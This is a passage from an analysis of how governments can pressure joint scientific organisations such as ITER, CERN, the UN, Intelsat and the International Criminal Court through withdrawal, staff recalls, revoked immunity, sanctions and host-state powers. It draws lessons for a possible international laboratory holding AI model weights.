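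Letting a former member keep its licences does little harm in fusion research, because the treaty requires ITER to publish its results after a reasonable time. It could matter much more if the licences covered the weights of an AI model. CERN's convention goes further than ITER's treaty, requiring CERN to make all its results generally available and barring it from military work. A government that leaves CERN can therefore still read the research without a licence.

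### A member leaves ITER halfway through construction

Six of ITER's seven members each owe 9.09 per cent of the construction cost, and Euratom owes the other 45.46 per cent. If one of the six gives notice of withdrawal in March 2027, its membership ends on 31 December 2028. Until then, it still owes its contributions and votes in the Council.

Suppose also that construction costs 10,000 units, so the member's share is 909, and that the member has received credit for half of its share when it leaves. This example applies ITER's rules to invented figures.

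| Part of the member's share | Units | Position when it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash already paid | 160 | ITER keeps it |
| Components that ITER has accepted | 240 | ITER owns them |
| Credited work on parts still in factories | 55 | The agency or its suppliers own the parts |
| Components under signed contracts, with no credit yet | 254 | ITER can claim delivery |
| Cash not yet paid | 200 | ITER can claim payment |

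The contributions in the first two rows are safe because ITER holds the 400 units' worth of cash and equipment (or whatever it has bought with the cash), and the treaty gives the member no right to a refund.

ITER's claim to the rest depends on Article 26 of the treaty, under which withdrawal "shall not affect the withdrawing Party's contribution to the construction cost". The former member could argue that this only stops it from asking for its money back. But under the next sentence, a party leaving during operation must "also" contribute to decommissioning, which makes more sense if the construction contribution remains payable. The article also preserves obligations that arose before the withdrawal, which helps ITER most where the agency had already signed a contract for a particular component.

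The amount would be harder to settle. The treaty leaves the figures to separate documents on value estimates and cost sharing, which the parties said they intended to apply (European Commission, 2006). Members can update their contributions only by unanimous decision. If costs rose after the withdrawal, the former member could say it had never agreed to the increase. It could also withhold the unfinished parts under its own export-control laws. The treaty does not specify whether the member would owe cash instead.

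If the former member delivered and paid nothing more, ITER would be short 509 units, made up of the 454 that had yet to earn credit and 55 units of credited work still in the factories. If the remaining members shared the shortfall in proportion to their existing contributions, Euratom would pay about 254 units and the other five about 51 each. All six would have to agree, because changes to the cost sharing need a unanimous vote. Before the end of 2028, the departing member could also block the decision.

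The actual cost would probably be higher, because a new supplier would have to start again on some parts and might lack the old supplier's trade secrets. ITER's free licence covers only the trade secrets in items it has received. ITER could try to take over the unfinished parts from the old suppliers, but it would need their agreement, the agency's agreement and an export licence.

ITER would also lose the member's share of the later costs. The withdrawal article does not require a former member to help pay for running the reactor, and one that left during construction would not have to pay for decommissioning either. A government that wanted to withdraw would therefore save money by leaving before the reactor started.

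## Who do the staff work for?

A government that turns against a joint project may also want to bring home the people it sent there. Whether it can depends mainly on who employs them. Some staff have a contract with the organisation itself. Others are on secondment, meaning an employer at home, often a ministry or national laboratory, lends them for a few years and keeps a job for them.

### Direct employment and secondment

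Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, the Director-General appoints and manages both groups, for terms of up to five years. ITER pays its direct employees from its own budget. When a member seconds an engineer, the secondment counts towards the member's contribution in kind, as a magnet would. The usual arrangement looks like this:

| | Direct employee | Secondee |
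|---|---|---|
| Pay | The organisation | The member or the home employer |
| Daily work | The Director-General | The Director-General |
| Promotion | The organisation | The home employer, for any career after the posting |
| Discipline | The organisation, subject to appeal | The organisation can end the posting, and the home employer can go further |
| Recall | No government can order it | The home employer can usually end the loan |

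The ban on taking instructions from governments also covers ITER's secondees, but a secondee who expects to return to a ministry in two years has good reason to avoid displeasing it.

Members also have some influence over direct employees. ITER appoints people on their qualifications but must also distribute posts in relation to each member's contribution. The Council appoints senior staff. It must vote unanimously to choose a Director-General or extend their term, so a hostile member could block the reappointment of a Director-General who had resisted it.

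Tax and pensions could give a government a further hold over its citizens. CERN taxes salaries internally, and its members exempt those salaries from national income tax. Favre explains that CERN also has its own staff rules, health insurance and pension fund, and that its employees have no other social security. Their home governments therefore have no pension to threaten them with. ITER's agreement on privileges and immunities also exempts salaries that are taxed internally, even for a member's own nationals, but it does not exempt pensions.

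### Why staff disputes go to a tribunal

An employee unfairly dismissed by CERN or ITER cannot normally sue in a national court, because the organisation is immune. If national courts could hear such cases, the host state's judges would decide whom the organisation must keep, and staff doing the same job in two countries might have different rights. International organisations therefore send staff disputes to an administrative tribunal, a standing court that applies the organisation's own staff rules. CERN uses the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva.

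In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights made the existence of such a remedy relevant to immunity. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. They never had a contract with the agency. A chain of companies supplied their services, and in 1990 one of those companies told them it would not renew the arrangement.

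German law sometimes treats temporary workers as employees of the business that uses them, if the firm supplying them had no official permit. Waite and Kennedy sued the European Space Agency on that basis. The agency claimed immunity, its Council refused to waive it, and the German labour courts declined to hear the claim. The two men then argued that Germany had denied them the right to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights.

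The judges in Strasbourg accepted that immunity had a legitimate purpose, to let organisations work without interference from individual governments. But states could not escape their human rights duties by handing work to an international organisation. A "material factor" was whether the men had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. The judges thought the men did, because they could have asked the agency's independent Appeals Board to decide whether they counted as staff, or sought damages from the firms that had hired them out. The court unanimously found no violation.

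The case was closer than that vote suggests. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the court did, had reached the same result by only seventeen votes to fifteen. According to a dissenting opinion, available on Lexploria, a claim against a foreign company could bring the men money at most, but they wanted a job with the agency.

Courts in several European countries have since gone further and refused immunity to organisations that offered no effective alternative to the national courts. So the founders of a joint laboratory in Europe would have a self-interested reason to give its staff a good tribunal. Without one, a national judge might hear the staff's claims, and the laboratory would lose part of its protection against the host state.

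### The American loyalty dispute, 1952–54

The hardest test of staff independence came at the UN in New York in autumn 1952, at the height of the American campaign against suspected communists. A federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American UN employees about communist membership and spying. Some refused to answer, citing their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves.

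The American government could not dismiss Americans on the United Nations staff, because it did not employ them. The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, could, and he asked three lawyers, from Britain, the United States and Belgium, for advice. They advised him not to employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to believe had been, was or was likely to be engaged in subversion or espionage against the United States. The preamble to the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), in which President Truman set up a screening system that January, records this advice.

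Lie adopted the advice in December 1952 and dismissed staff who had refused to answer. In the pamphlet *U.N. Judgment Day*, Alice Widener, a fierce critic of the UN, complained that he also paid indemnities to those with permanent contracts, and asked why they should be paid if they were guilty of misconduct.

Twenty-one Americans appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, and eleven won in August 1953. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie that spring, summarised the judgments in a United Nations (1953) report on personnel policy. The Tribunal held that a permanent appointment could be ended only on the grounds listed in the staff rules. Unsatisfactory service was one of these, but it did not cover conduct outside work, and Lie could not skip the disciplinary procedure. According to Widener, the ten who lost had held temporary contracts, which the Secretary-General could end at his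 discretion.

No ITER appointment runs for more than five years, so a government that wanted a staff member removed would not need a dismissal if it could persuade the Director-General to let the contract expire. The UN deliberately favoured permanent posts in its early years, partly to protect the independence of its staff.

The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of the eleven and to compensate the other seven, with damages that Time magazine put at $6,000 to $40,000. The tribunal's statute allowed Hammarskjöld to decline to take the four back. He did so, and in October the tribunal awarded them money instead.

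The eleven awards came to $179,420, and the members had to vote the funds. The United States, which paid 35.12 per cent of the budget, would have owed about $63,000, and it objected to paying people it considered disloyal. The United Nations' *Supplementary Estimates for the Financial Year 1953* (1953) shows that the General Assembly's budget committee spent days on the question in December 1953. Canada, Colombia and Britain proposed asking the International Court of Justice, and the Assembly asked the Court whether it had the right "on any grounds" to refuse to pay.

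The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Dismissals by UN* (1954) that the United States and Greece told the International Court of Justice that the UN General Assembly could refuse to pay compensation the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to dismissed staff, while France, Britain and the Netherlands argued that it could not. The court held by nine votes to three that the Assembly had to pay, in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954).

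Under the tribunal's statute, its judgments were "final and without appeal", and the Assembly could remove one of the tribunal's members only if all the others agreed that he was unsuitable. The judges therefore concluded that the tribunal was a real court and not an advisory committee. The Secretary-General had signed the employment contracts on behalf of the UN, so the UN, as a legal person, was the losing party. The judgments also bound the Assembly, because it was an organ of the UN.

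The American side replied that the Charter gave the Assembly control of the budget, and that a body the Assembly had created could not override that power. The court answered that some spending in any budget goes to obligations the organisation has already incurred, which the Assembly must meet. National parliaments also create courts whose rulings bind them.

The Charter didn't mention a staff tribunal, so the judges used the reasoning of their 1949 opinion on Bernadotte's murder, that the UN has the powers it needs to do its work. Because the UN was immune in national courts, its staff would have had no remedy without a tribunal, and the judges thought this would hardly fit the Charter's aim of promoting freedom and justice.

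The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had set an awkward precedent in 1946 by refusing to pay some of its own tribunal's awards while it was dissolving. The court declined to say whether the League had been right, and held that the circumstances and the rules were too different for the case to matter.

A month after the opinion, Congress passed a resolution against using American money for the awards. But in December 1954 the American delegate told the budget committee that his government disagreed with the court but would respect its authority, according to a United Nations (1954) committee report. The committee agreed that the UN should pay. It also considered Hammarskjöld's proposal for a $250,000 fund to cover tribunal awards, filled from the staff assessment, an internal levy on UN salaries, so that members would not have to approve money for each award. The United States supported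 the fund, perhaps because it made the payments easier to accept at home. The Assembly adopted its resolution on the awards by 52 votes to 5, according to the United Nations (1954) voting record.

So the UN's most powerful member, also its host and largest contributor, failed to stop the payments. It had more success in keeping the staff from returning, since none of the four whom the tribunal had ordered the UN to reinstate got their jobs back.

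Members could also weaken the system for later cases. The court said the Assembly was free to amend the tribunal's statute, provide for review of future judgments or abolish the tribunal. On the day it sent its question to the court, the Assembly limited compensation to two years' net base salary, except in exceptional cases. The founders of a new organisation could avoid this by writing the tribunal's powers into the treaty. ITER has a partial safeguard, because its Council can amend the staff regulations only by unanimous vote.

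### What direct employment cannot stop

A government can prevent an employee from doing part of a job without changing the employment contract, for example by not granting an engineer a visa to inspect a component in a factory. ITER's agreement on privileges requires the parties to take "all appropriate measures to facilitate" the entry of staff, which is weaker than a duty to admit a particular person. The United States is not a party to the agreement and has not accepted this duty in that form.

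A host can also attach conditions to residence. An American immigration law of December 1952 required foreign UN staff who wanted to keep immigrant status to waive some of their privileges and immunities.

Immunity for official acts is stronger. It continues after someone leaves ITER, and members must grant it to their own nationals. A government could not prosecute a returning engineer for a report he had written at work. But immunity would not cover questions about his politics, like those American investigators asked in 1952. It also does not oblige a bank to serve someone a government has sanctioned, as officials of the International Criminal Court have found.

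A staff member's home state has the most power over them. It can refuse to renew their passport, or make it a crime for its citizens to work on the project. ITER staff are exempt from military service, but no member has to exempt its own nationals, so a government could call up its engineers during construction. Visiting scientists are even more exposed, as those attached to Russian institutes were at CERN after 2022.

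### Security clearances

A laboratory that guarded model weights would be more vulnerable than ITER to this kind of pressure. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere, so the laboratory would have to check everyone with access to them. It would have no police or intelligence files of its own, so each member would have to vet its own citizens, as NATO's members do for NATO posts.

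The 1953 screening order is a useful precedent for how an organisation could use members' files while keeping the final decision. The UN sent Washington the name of each American it employed or was thinking of employing. Officials searched the files of the FBI and other agencies, and if they found something damaging, the FBI investigated fully. From June 1953 a loyalty board could hold a hearing, at which the person could call witnesses. The board then advised the Secretary-General whether there was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the American government, and he decided what to do. By November the board had sent him no such findings. The order also allowed the United States to make the same arrangement with other international organisations.

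A security clearance normally works differently, because the state that issues it can also withdraw it. An employee who lost it would keep the contract and salary but could no longer enter the rooms where the work was done. A government might withdraw a clearance because a foreign intelligence service had recruited the employee, or because the government itself wanted to cripple the laboratory. The Director-General might be unable to tell which, since the evidence would probably be secret. A tribunal could award compensation, but it could not make a government issue a new clearance.

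The laboratory could treat a member's finding as advice and leave the decision to the Director-General, perhaps with a panel of vetting officers from several members. That would stop one government from removing people at will. But a government would be less willing to share secrets with a laboratory that might ignore its warnings, and an actual spy would be more likely to keep his access.

If members insisted on controlling clearances, the laboratory could still spread essential jobs across nationalities, so that no government could stop the work by withdrawing clearances from its own citizens. This would be difficult because much of the experience of training the largest models is in a few countries. The laboratory would have to train replacements from other members before it needed them.

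## What can a member government still do once the organisation exists?

A member government can still act against the organisation without touching its property or entering its premises. It can withdraw security clearances, stop paying, leave, cancel the legal status the organisation has in that country, forbid its companies to deal with the organisation, or close the national market to it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because the size of its economy makes these measures powerful. A smaller member could take the same steps but would do much less damage.

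### Stopping payment and leaving

The easiest thing a member government can do is stop paying, because its legislature only has to leave the money out of the budget. Congress has also used funding to influence what an organisation does. A 1982 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, barred the American contribution to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, if UNESCO adopted a policy of licensing journalists or censoring news. In 2011 the United States stopped all payments to UNESCO, under other laws, because the agency had admitted Palestine as a member. The United States lost its vote two years later, but UNESCO could not collect the money. The United States agreed to pay its arrears only when it rejoined in 2023, under a different president.

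A member government can also order a withdrawal quickly. On 7 January 2026 President Trump told government departments to stop taking part in and funding 66 bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The State Department's reasons were that the bodies were redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests, according to a comment by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

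The full list, in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes scientific bodies such as the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, the UN University, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its counterpart for biodiversity. ITER is not on the list. Neither are CERN and EMBL, but the United States is not a member of either.

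The United States is leaving fewer than 66 international organisations, although its withdrawal order has 66 entries. Some entries are looser groupings, such as the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact. Others are parts of the UN, to which the United States still belongs, and the order defines withdrawal from these as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

In 1996 Congress passed a law telling the president to ensure that the United States took part in the International Cotton Advisory Committee as a full member. Thirty years later a president ordered the country out. The order's only qualification was a general requirement that departments act consistently with the law. So a domestic statute may be weak protection against withdrawal, even when its wording is clear.

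ITER is not among the 66 organisations on Trump's list, but it could still be added, because he wrote that his review of other organisations was continuing. The same order would have less effect on ITER than on most of the 66, because a president could not shorten the treaty's notice period or cancel the American share of the construction cost. However, the treaty could not force Congress to fund that share.

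### Immunity by presidential order

Most countries accept an organisation's immunities by ratifying a treaty. The United States often relies on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 instead. An organisation qualifies if the United States participates in it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the president designates it by executive order. The organisation can then make contracts, own property and sue. It has "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Officials may not search or confiscate its property, and its archives are inviolable.

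Under the US International Organizations Immunities Act, the president may withhold or limit any of an organisation's privileges in the light of its functions. He may also at any time end them all by revoking its designation under the Act, for abuse of its privileges "or for any other reason". The relevant section does not require notice, a vote in Congress or the agreement of the other members.

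*Executive Order 13451* (Bush, 2007) gave ITER its American status on these terms on 19 November 2007, the month after its founding treaty came into force. The order bases American participation on ordinary legislation: the Energy Policy Act of 2005 and the laws that fund the Department of Energy. It also preserves any other immunities that ITER may acquire by law. In *President Bush Issues Executive Order Designating ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007), the U.S. Department of Energy called the resulting privileges "limited" and said that the designation fulfilled American commitments to the project.

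A president who revoked the designation would probably break the founding treaty, which obliges each member to grant the immunities that ITER needs. ITER could protest, but an American judge might be unable to enforce the treaty, because many treaties have no direct force in American courts without implementing law (Perkins and Pei 2019, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). The practical loss would be modest, because ITER does its work in France and most American components belong to the American side until they arrive there. An organisation with a data centre in the United States would lose much more.

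No president seems to have used revocation as a punishment. The U.S. Code lists eleven revoked orders, all for bodies that had closed or been replaced by a successor. One covered the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which had dissolved the year before the revocation. Presidents have sometimes granted less than the full set of immunities. Interpol, the international police organisation, received only limited privileges in 1983, and later presidents changed the terms in 1995 and 2009.

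Leaving an organisation may have the same effect as revocation. The Act covers only organisations "in which the United States participates", and the January 2026 list includes some that presidents had designated under it, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Trump's order does not mention their immunities. A former employee or supplier who wanted to sue one of them in an American court could now argue that the organisation has no immunity.

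### How *Jam v. IFC* narrowed the immunity

American judges have also reduced the protection the 1945 Act gives, without any change in its wording. A village and a group of farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank group that lends to private business, in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They said that a coal-fired power station the IFC had helped to finance was polluting their surroundings.

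The dispute was over the meaning of "the same immunity from suit" in the 1945 Act. In 1945 American courts refused almost all claims against foreign governments. The United States began moving to a narrower rule in 1952, and Congress put that rule into a statute in 1976, so a foreign government can now be sued over its commercial activities. The IFC argued that the Act fixed international organisations' immunity at its 1945 level. An appeals court in Washington had accepted this view in a 1998 case.

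The Supreme Court rejected the IFC's argument in February 2019 by seven votes to one, with one judge not taking part, according to the docket for *No. 17-1011*. Chief Justice John Roberts read "the same" to mean that an organisation's immunity changes whenever that of foreign governments does. The IFC had also argued that organisations need wider immunity than governments because otherwise one member's courts could interfere with goals that all the members share. The majority thought the wording clear enough to decide the case without settling that point. It added that the Act only sets a default, and that founders can write broader immunity into an organisation's charter.

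Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought that Congress had wanted to encourage organisations to settle in the United States, and that many of them would now be unsure whether their central work counted as commercial. He also noted that the president could already withdraw immunity from an organisation that did not deserve it.

The villagers eventually lost because the exception for commercial activity requires a close connection with the United States, and the lower courts found that their claim was essentially about conduct in India. The ruling matters more to an organisation that buys equipment in the United States. An American company that ITER had not paid could argue that the contract was commercial and sue in an American court. When Fougerolle's consortium was in dispute with CERN over the price of a tunnel, the Swiss judges refused to treat commercial disputes differently.

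The United States did not join the other members' agreement on ITER's immunities, so US judges can decide the details. ITER's members could follow the US Supreme Court's hint and specify the immunities in the founding treaty, but every member would have to agree, including the United States. Founders of a new organisation could avoid this problem by requiring every member, before joining, to ratify the same agreement on immunities and pass any law needed to apply it.

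### Intelsat and the American market

Intelsat, which built and owned the first worldwide satellite communications system, shows how much a large member can do without withdrawing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat to the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted influence in developing countries and a quick success against the Soviet Union in space. His government also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to work with other countries on a global system, and the first agreements followed in 1964.

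These agreements were explicitly temporary, and they favoured the United States. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share of the votes to 60.1 per cent. A limit on the votes of new members kept that share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Comsat managed the system on behalf of all the members.

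The other members had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For certain decisions, including those on the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

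Intelsat's members invested capital in proportion to their shares, paid for the service they used, and received a return on their investment. In the early years each member owned an undivided share of the satellites, because Intelsat was still a consortium without its own legal personality. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered the world by 1969.

The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973, after four years of negotiation. They turned Intelsat into an international organisation that owned the satellites itself, although members kept their investment shares. They also capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. The United States had wanted to keep a ban on regional satellite systems, but the agreements included a procedure for approving them.

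The American government accepted a smaller voting share because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, in exchange for quick agreement and control of the early technical choices. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Under the organisation's new limits, no later American government could restore the old voting shares by itself.

But the American vote mattered less once customers could buy the same service elsewhere. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut prices in rich countries to keep their business, and its rules against price discrimination then required it to cut them in poor countries too, where it had few competitors. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American interest in running a system for the developing world.

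American policy encouraged some of this competition. In 1984 President Reagan declared that private international satellite systems were in the national interest, and an American company, PanAmSat, became one of Intelsat's main rivals. Such companies complained that Intelsat had tax exemptions and immunity from lawsuits, and that its owners included the national telephone companies that bought satellite capacity.

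Congress responded in March 2000 with the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act. It gave Intelsat until 2001 to become a private company on terms that would promote competition. Otherwise the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, was to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market for many of its services. The Act also required a sale of shares to outside investors and an end to the business's privileges and immunities.

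In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company registered in Bermuda. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to ensure that the company kept serving countries that depended on it. The Federal Communications Commission licensed most of the company's satellites, which gave the American regulator more direct power over the system than the United States had held as a member.

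Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation mainly to competition and the end of the Cold War, and the timing partly supports this. Inmarsat, a similar organisation for ships at sea, privatised in 1999, before the ORBIT Act. Eutelsat, the European regional organisation, privatised in the same month as Intelsat, although the Act did not apply to it. Intelsat had already moved some satellites into a separate company, New Skies, in 1998, and its members decided in October 1999 to privatise the rest.

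But they made that decision under threat, because the House of Representatives had passed an earlier version of the bill in May 1998, and by 1999 every member knew that Congress might close the largest market. Competition probably explains why Intelsat became a company, since most rich members no longer had much reason to keep a treaty organisation. The ORBIT Act better explains the deadline and the conditions, because without it, members who wanted a slower change, or a company that kept some of its privileges, would have had a stronger position.

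Intelsat's treaty did not protect it from a member's power over its own market. Through the ORBIT Act, Congress gave instructions to an American regulator about the American market, and Intelsat's members then amended their own agreement. The Act did not seize a satellite or change any member's vote. An organisation that sells nothing, like CERN, is much less exposed to this kind of pressure because it has no customers for a member to take away.

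### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Sanctions can cut an organisation off from suppliers and banks as well as customers. The United States has used sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for genocide and war crimes, though it is not one of the court's 125 members. A member of a joint project could leave and then do the same.

The United States rejects the International Criminal Court's (ICC) power to prosecute citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. Tension rose in 2024, when the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on people involved in such cases, which the Treasury put into effect through OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025). In August 2026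 the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, to the sanctions list, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). The ICC said in a statement that the United States had sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors.

The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the sanctioned chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The two accounts are compatible. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but it remained in dispute whether the company or the court had made that decision.

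Either way, the order affected evidence and correspondence in The Hague without any American official entering the building. Inviolability protects an archive from a police search, but it does not oblige a foreign company to keep running the software that holds it. Companies may also go further than sanctions law requires, because the penalties for violations are heavy and one customer is rarely worth the risk.

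The International Criminal Court announced in autumn 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package that the German government had commissioned. A year later, when Anderson (2026) interviewed the scholar Benjamin Thorne for *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot*, the court was still working to reduce its dependence on American technology. Thorne suggested that the US government might be using the court to test methods it could apply to other institutions.

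On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The measure froze any assets the court had under American jurisdiction and gave American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim was to cripple the court's ability to act against Americans and that he expected American allies to join the effort.

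The Treasury issued four licences the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One allows the business needed to keep the court running and lasts 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover information technology, the pension plan and matters concerning the court's detainees. According to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that the technology licence has no end date and that American companies may go on supplying and maintaining the court's business software. The court has therefore kept the service it most feared losing, but it depends on American permission, which the Treasury can withdraw.

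The sanctions have also put pressure on the court's members. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that when the members met at the end of November 2026, they discussed how to delay or soften the sanctions and who might lead talks with Washington. Diplomats did not expect agreement on reforms, but several said privately that the members could clarify the court's power to prosecute serving leaders of non-member states, one of the main American complaints.

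The International Criminal Court's defenders have had to turn to American judges. Human Rights Watch and three other organisations sued in a US federal court in August 2026. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing the American government to overturn the sanctions on them and the underlying order. If they succeed, it will be under American law, because the United States never accepted the court's founding treaty.

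A member of CERN or ITER would have less freedom than the United States had here. If a member that had ratified CERN's Protocol froze CERN's bank account, it would probably break its promise not to seize the organisation's property, and CERN could take it to binding arbitration. An order telling the member's own companies to stop supplying CERN would be harder to challenge, because it would not take anything CERN owns. ITER's members have also kept the right to apply their export-control laws. And a government that wanted to impose sanctions could give notice of withdrawal, wait until its membership ended, and then impose them, owing the organisation little beyond its existing debts.

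### Which measures the legal form weakens

The legal form protects best against measures that interfere with the organisation's own rights. The United States could not use a statute to recover its old majority in Intelsat, or an executive order to take back equipment that ITER already owns. These limits do not depend on the goodwill of American courts, because the organisation holds the property and the other members control the rules.

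Legal personality and a host-state agreement give an organisation much less protection when a government gives orders to people and bodies under its own authority. In the United States, Congress decides what the Treasury pays, judges interpret the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, and American companies have to obey US sanctions wherever their customers are. The organisation may have a good legal claim against the government in some of these cases, but it has to keep operating in the meantime.

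The harm one country can do depends on how much the organisation relies on it. If Slovenia forbade its companies to supply CERN, CERN could buy elsewhere. The International Criminal Court could not replace its American software quickly, even with the support of its 125 members.

Founders can reduce the risk by having each member promise in the treaty not to sanction the organisation or obstruct its suppliers, and accept compulsory arbitration if it breaks that promise. They can also keep a reserve fund to cover a missing contribution and avoid depending on one country for essential services. Avoiding that dependence is the most useful precaution against a government that ignores its treaties, but it is also the most difficult to follow when the best supplier is in the member state most likely to cause trouble.

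## What can the host state do to the organisation?

An organisation usually depends most on its host state, which controls the land under its laboratory, its power supply, the border its staff cross and the only police force nearby. The host-state agreement normally forbids officials to enter the premises or seize equipment without the organisation's consent, but the organisation could not stop them by force.

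### What the host supplies

An annex to the ITER treaty, published by the European Commission, requires Euratom, as host party, to provide a free site, roads, sewers, data connections and enough cooling water to carry away an average of 450 megawatts of heat. The power supply must deliver pulses of up to 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear power station, and 120 megawatts continuously, even during maintenance of the connection. The host must also provide emergency services, security alarms and radioactive waste disposal. These duties last as long as the treaty. ITER cannot replace the host's national grid the way it can look for another factory if a member stops making magnets.

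An organisation also needs the host's legal powers to grow. When CERN planned its second laboratory, France promised 411 hectares next to the existing site, but CERN could not compel farmers to sell. Taittinger records that the French parliament passed a law in July 1971 allowing an exceptional procedure to obtain the land in time, and that a decree that December declared the purchase to be of public utility.

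The host also decides who can reach the site. Switzerland has given up much of this power in its agreement with CERN, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955). Switzerland's ordinary restrictions on the entry and residence of foreigners do not apply to CERN's staff, members' delegates or anyone CERN invites, and it must help delegates enter regardless of its relations with their governments. It has kept more control over its own citizens. CERN and the government agree a short list of Swiss employees who are exempt from military service, and in a mobilisation the Director-General can only ask for the others' call-up to be deferred.

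CERN normally directs emergency operations on its own premises, but under the *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (United Nations, 2016), a host state takes command if it "considers that the emergency is endangering its security". The host must consult CERN about the possible effects on CERN's installations. A separate radiation safety agreement, which CERN (2010) submitted to its Council in draft, confirms that either host may ask CERN to suspend operation of its facilities for national security reasons.

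These powers are reasonable, since a radiation leak would spread beyond CERN's site. But they would let a hostile government use the security exception to take over the site, and CERN probably could not get to arbitration until the officials were already inside.

### How a host-state agreement ends

Either CERN or Switzerland can end the 1955 agreement with two years' notice, and neither has to give a reason beyond the failure of talks on a revision. Disputes about the agreement's meaning go to a tribunal of three. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the president. If they disagree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. The tribunal had to be set up as soon as the agreement came into force, which makes it harder for a later government to avoid a case by refusing to appoint anyone.

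The treaty that divides responsibilities at the site between France and Switzerland, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), lapses on the same day as either country's agreement with CERN. If Switzerland ended its agreement, the rules on where French and Swiss police may act would therefore end too. Either host can also leave the 2016 emergency agreement with a year's notice.

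But Switzerland would still be a member of CERN and bound by the founding convention, which puts the seat at Geneva. CERN would keep its equipment, but its immunity in the Swiss courts would no longer be secure. Two years would be long enough to negotiate a new agreement or move an office, but not to replace an accelerator.

The International Court of Justice considered a very similar clause in 1980. After Egypt made peace with Israel in March 1979, Arab members of the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to move its regional office out of Alexandria. The WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt provided for consultation and then two years' notice, and governments disagreed about whether this applied to a move. In an advisory opinion, the court found that, whichever reading was right, the WHO and Egypt were obliged to consult each other in good faith about whether and how to move the office, negotiate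 an orderly transfer and allow a reasonable time for it. The office stayed in Alexandria for another two decades.

The court derived these duties from the relationship between an organisation and its host, so a host that wanted an organisation to leave would owe them too. A government that evicted a laboratory in a week would probably be acting unlawfully even if the host-state agreement had no notice clause.

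Arbitration can settle a dispute while the host still wants the organisation to stay. Germany and EMBL arbitrated over their 1974 headquarters agreement, and the tribunal issued its award on 29 June 1990. According to the abstract of the *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* (2021), the case concerned exemptions from customs duties and tax, and how far the Director-General should be treated like a diplomat. EMBL remained in Heidelberg. In three other cases, the members disagreed about something much larger than tax, and what happened to the assets depended mostly on where they were.

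### Egypt keeps an arms manufacturer

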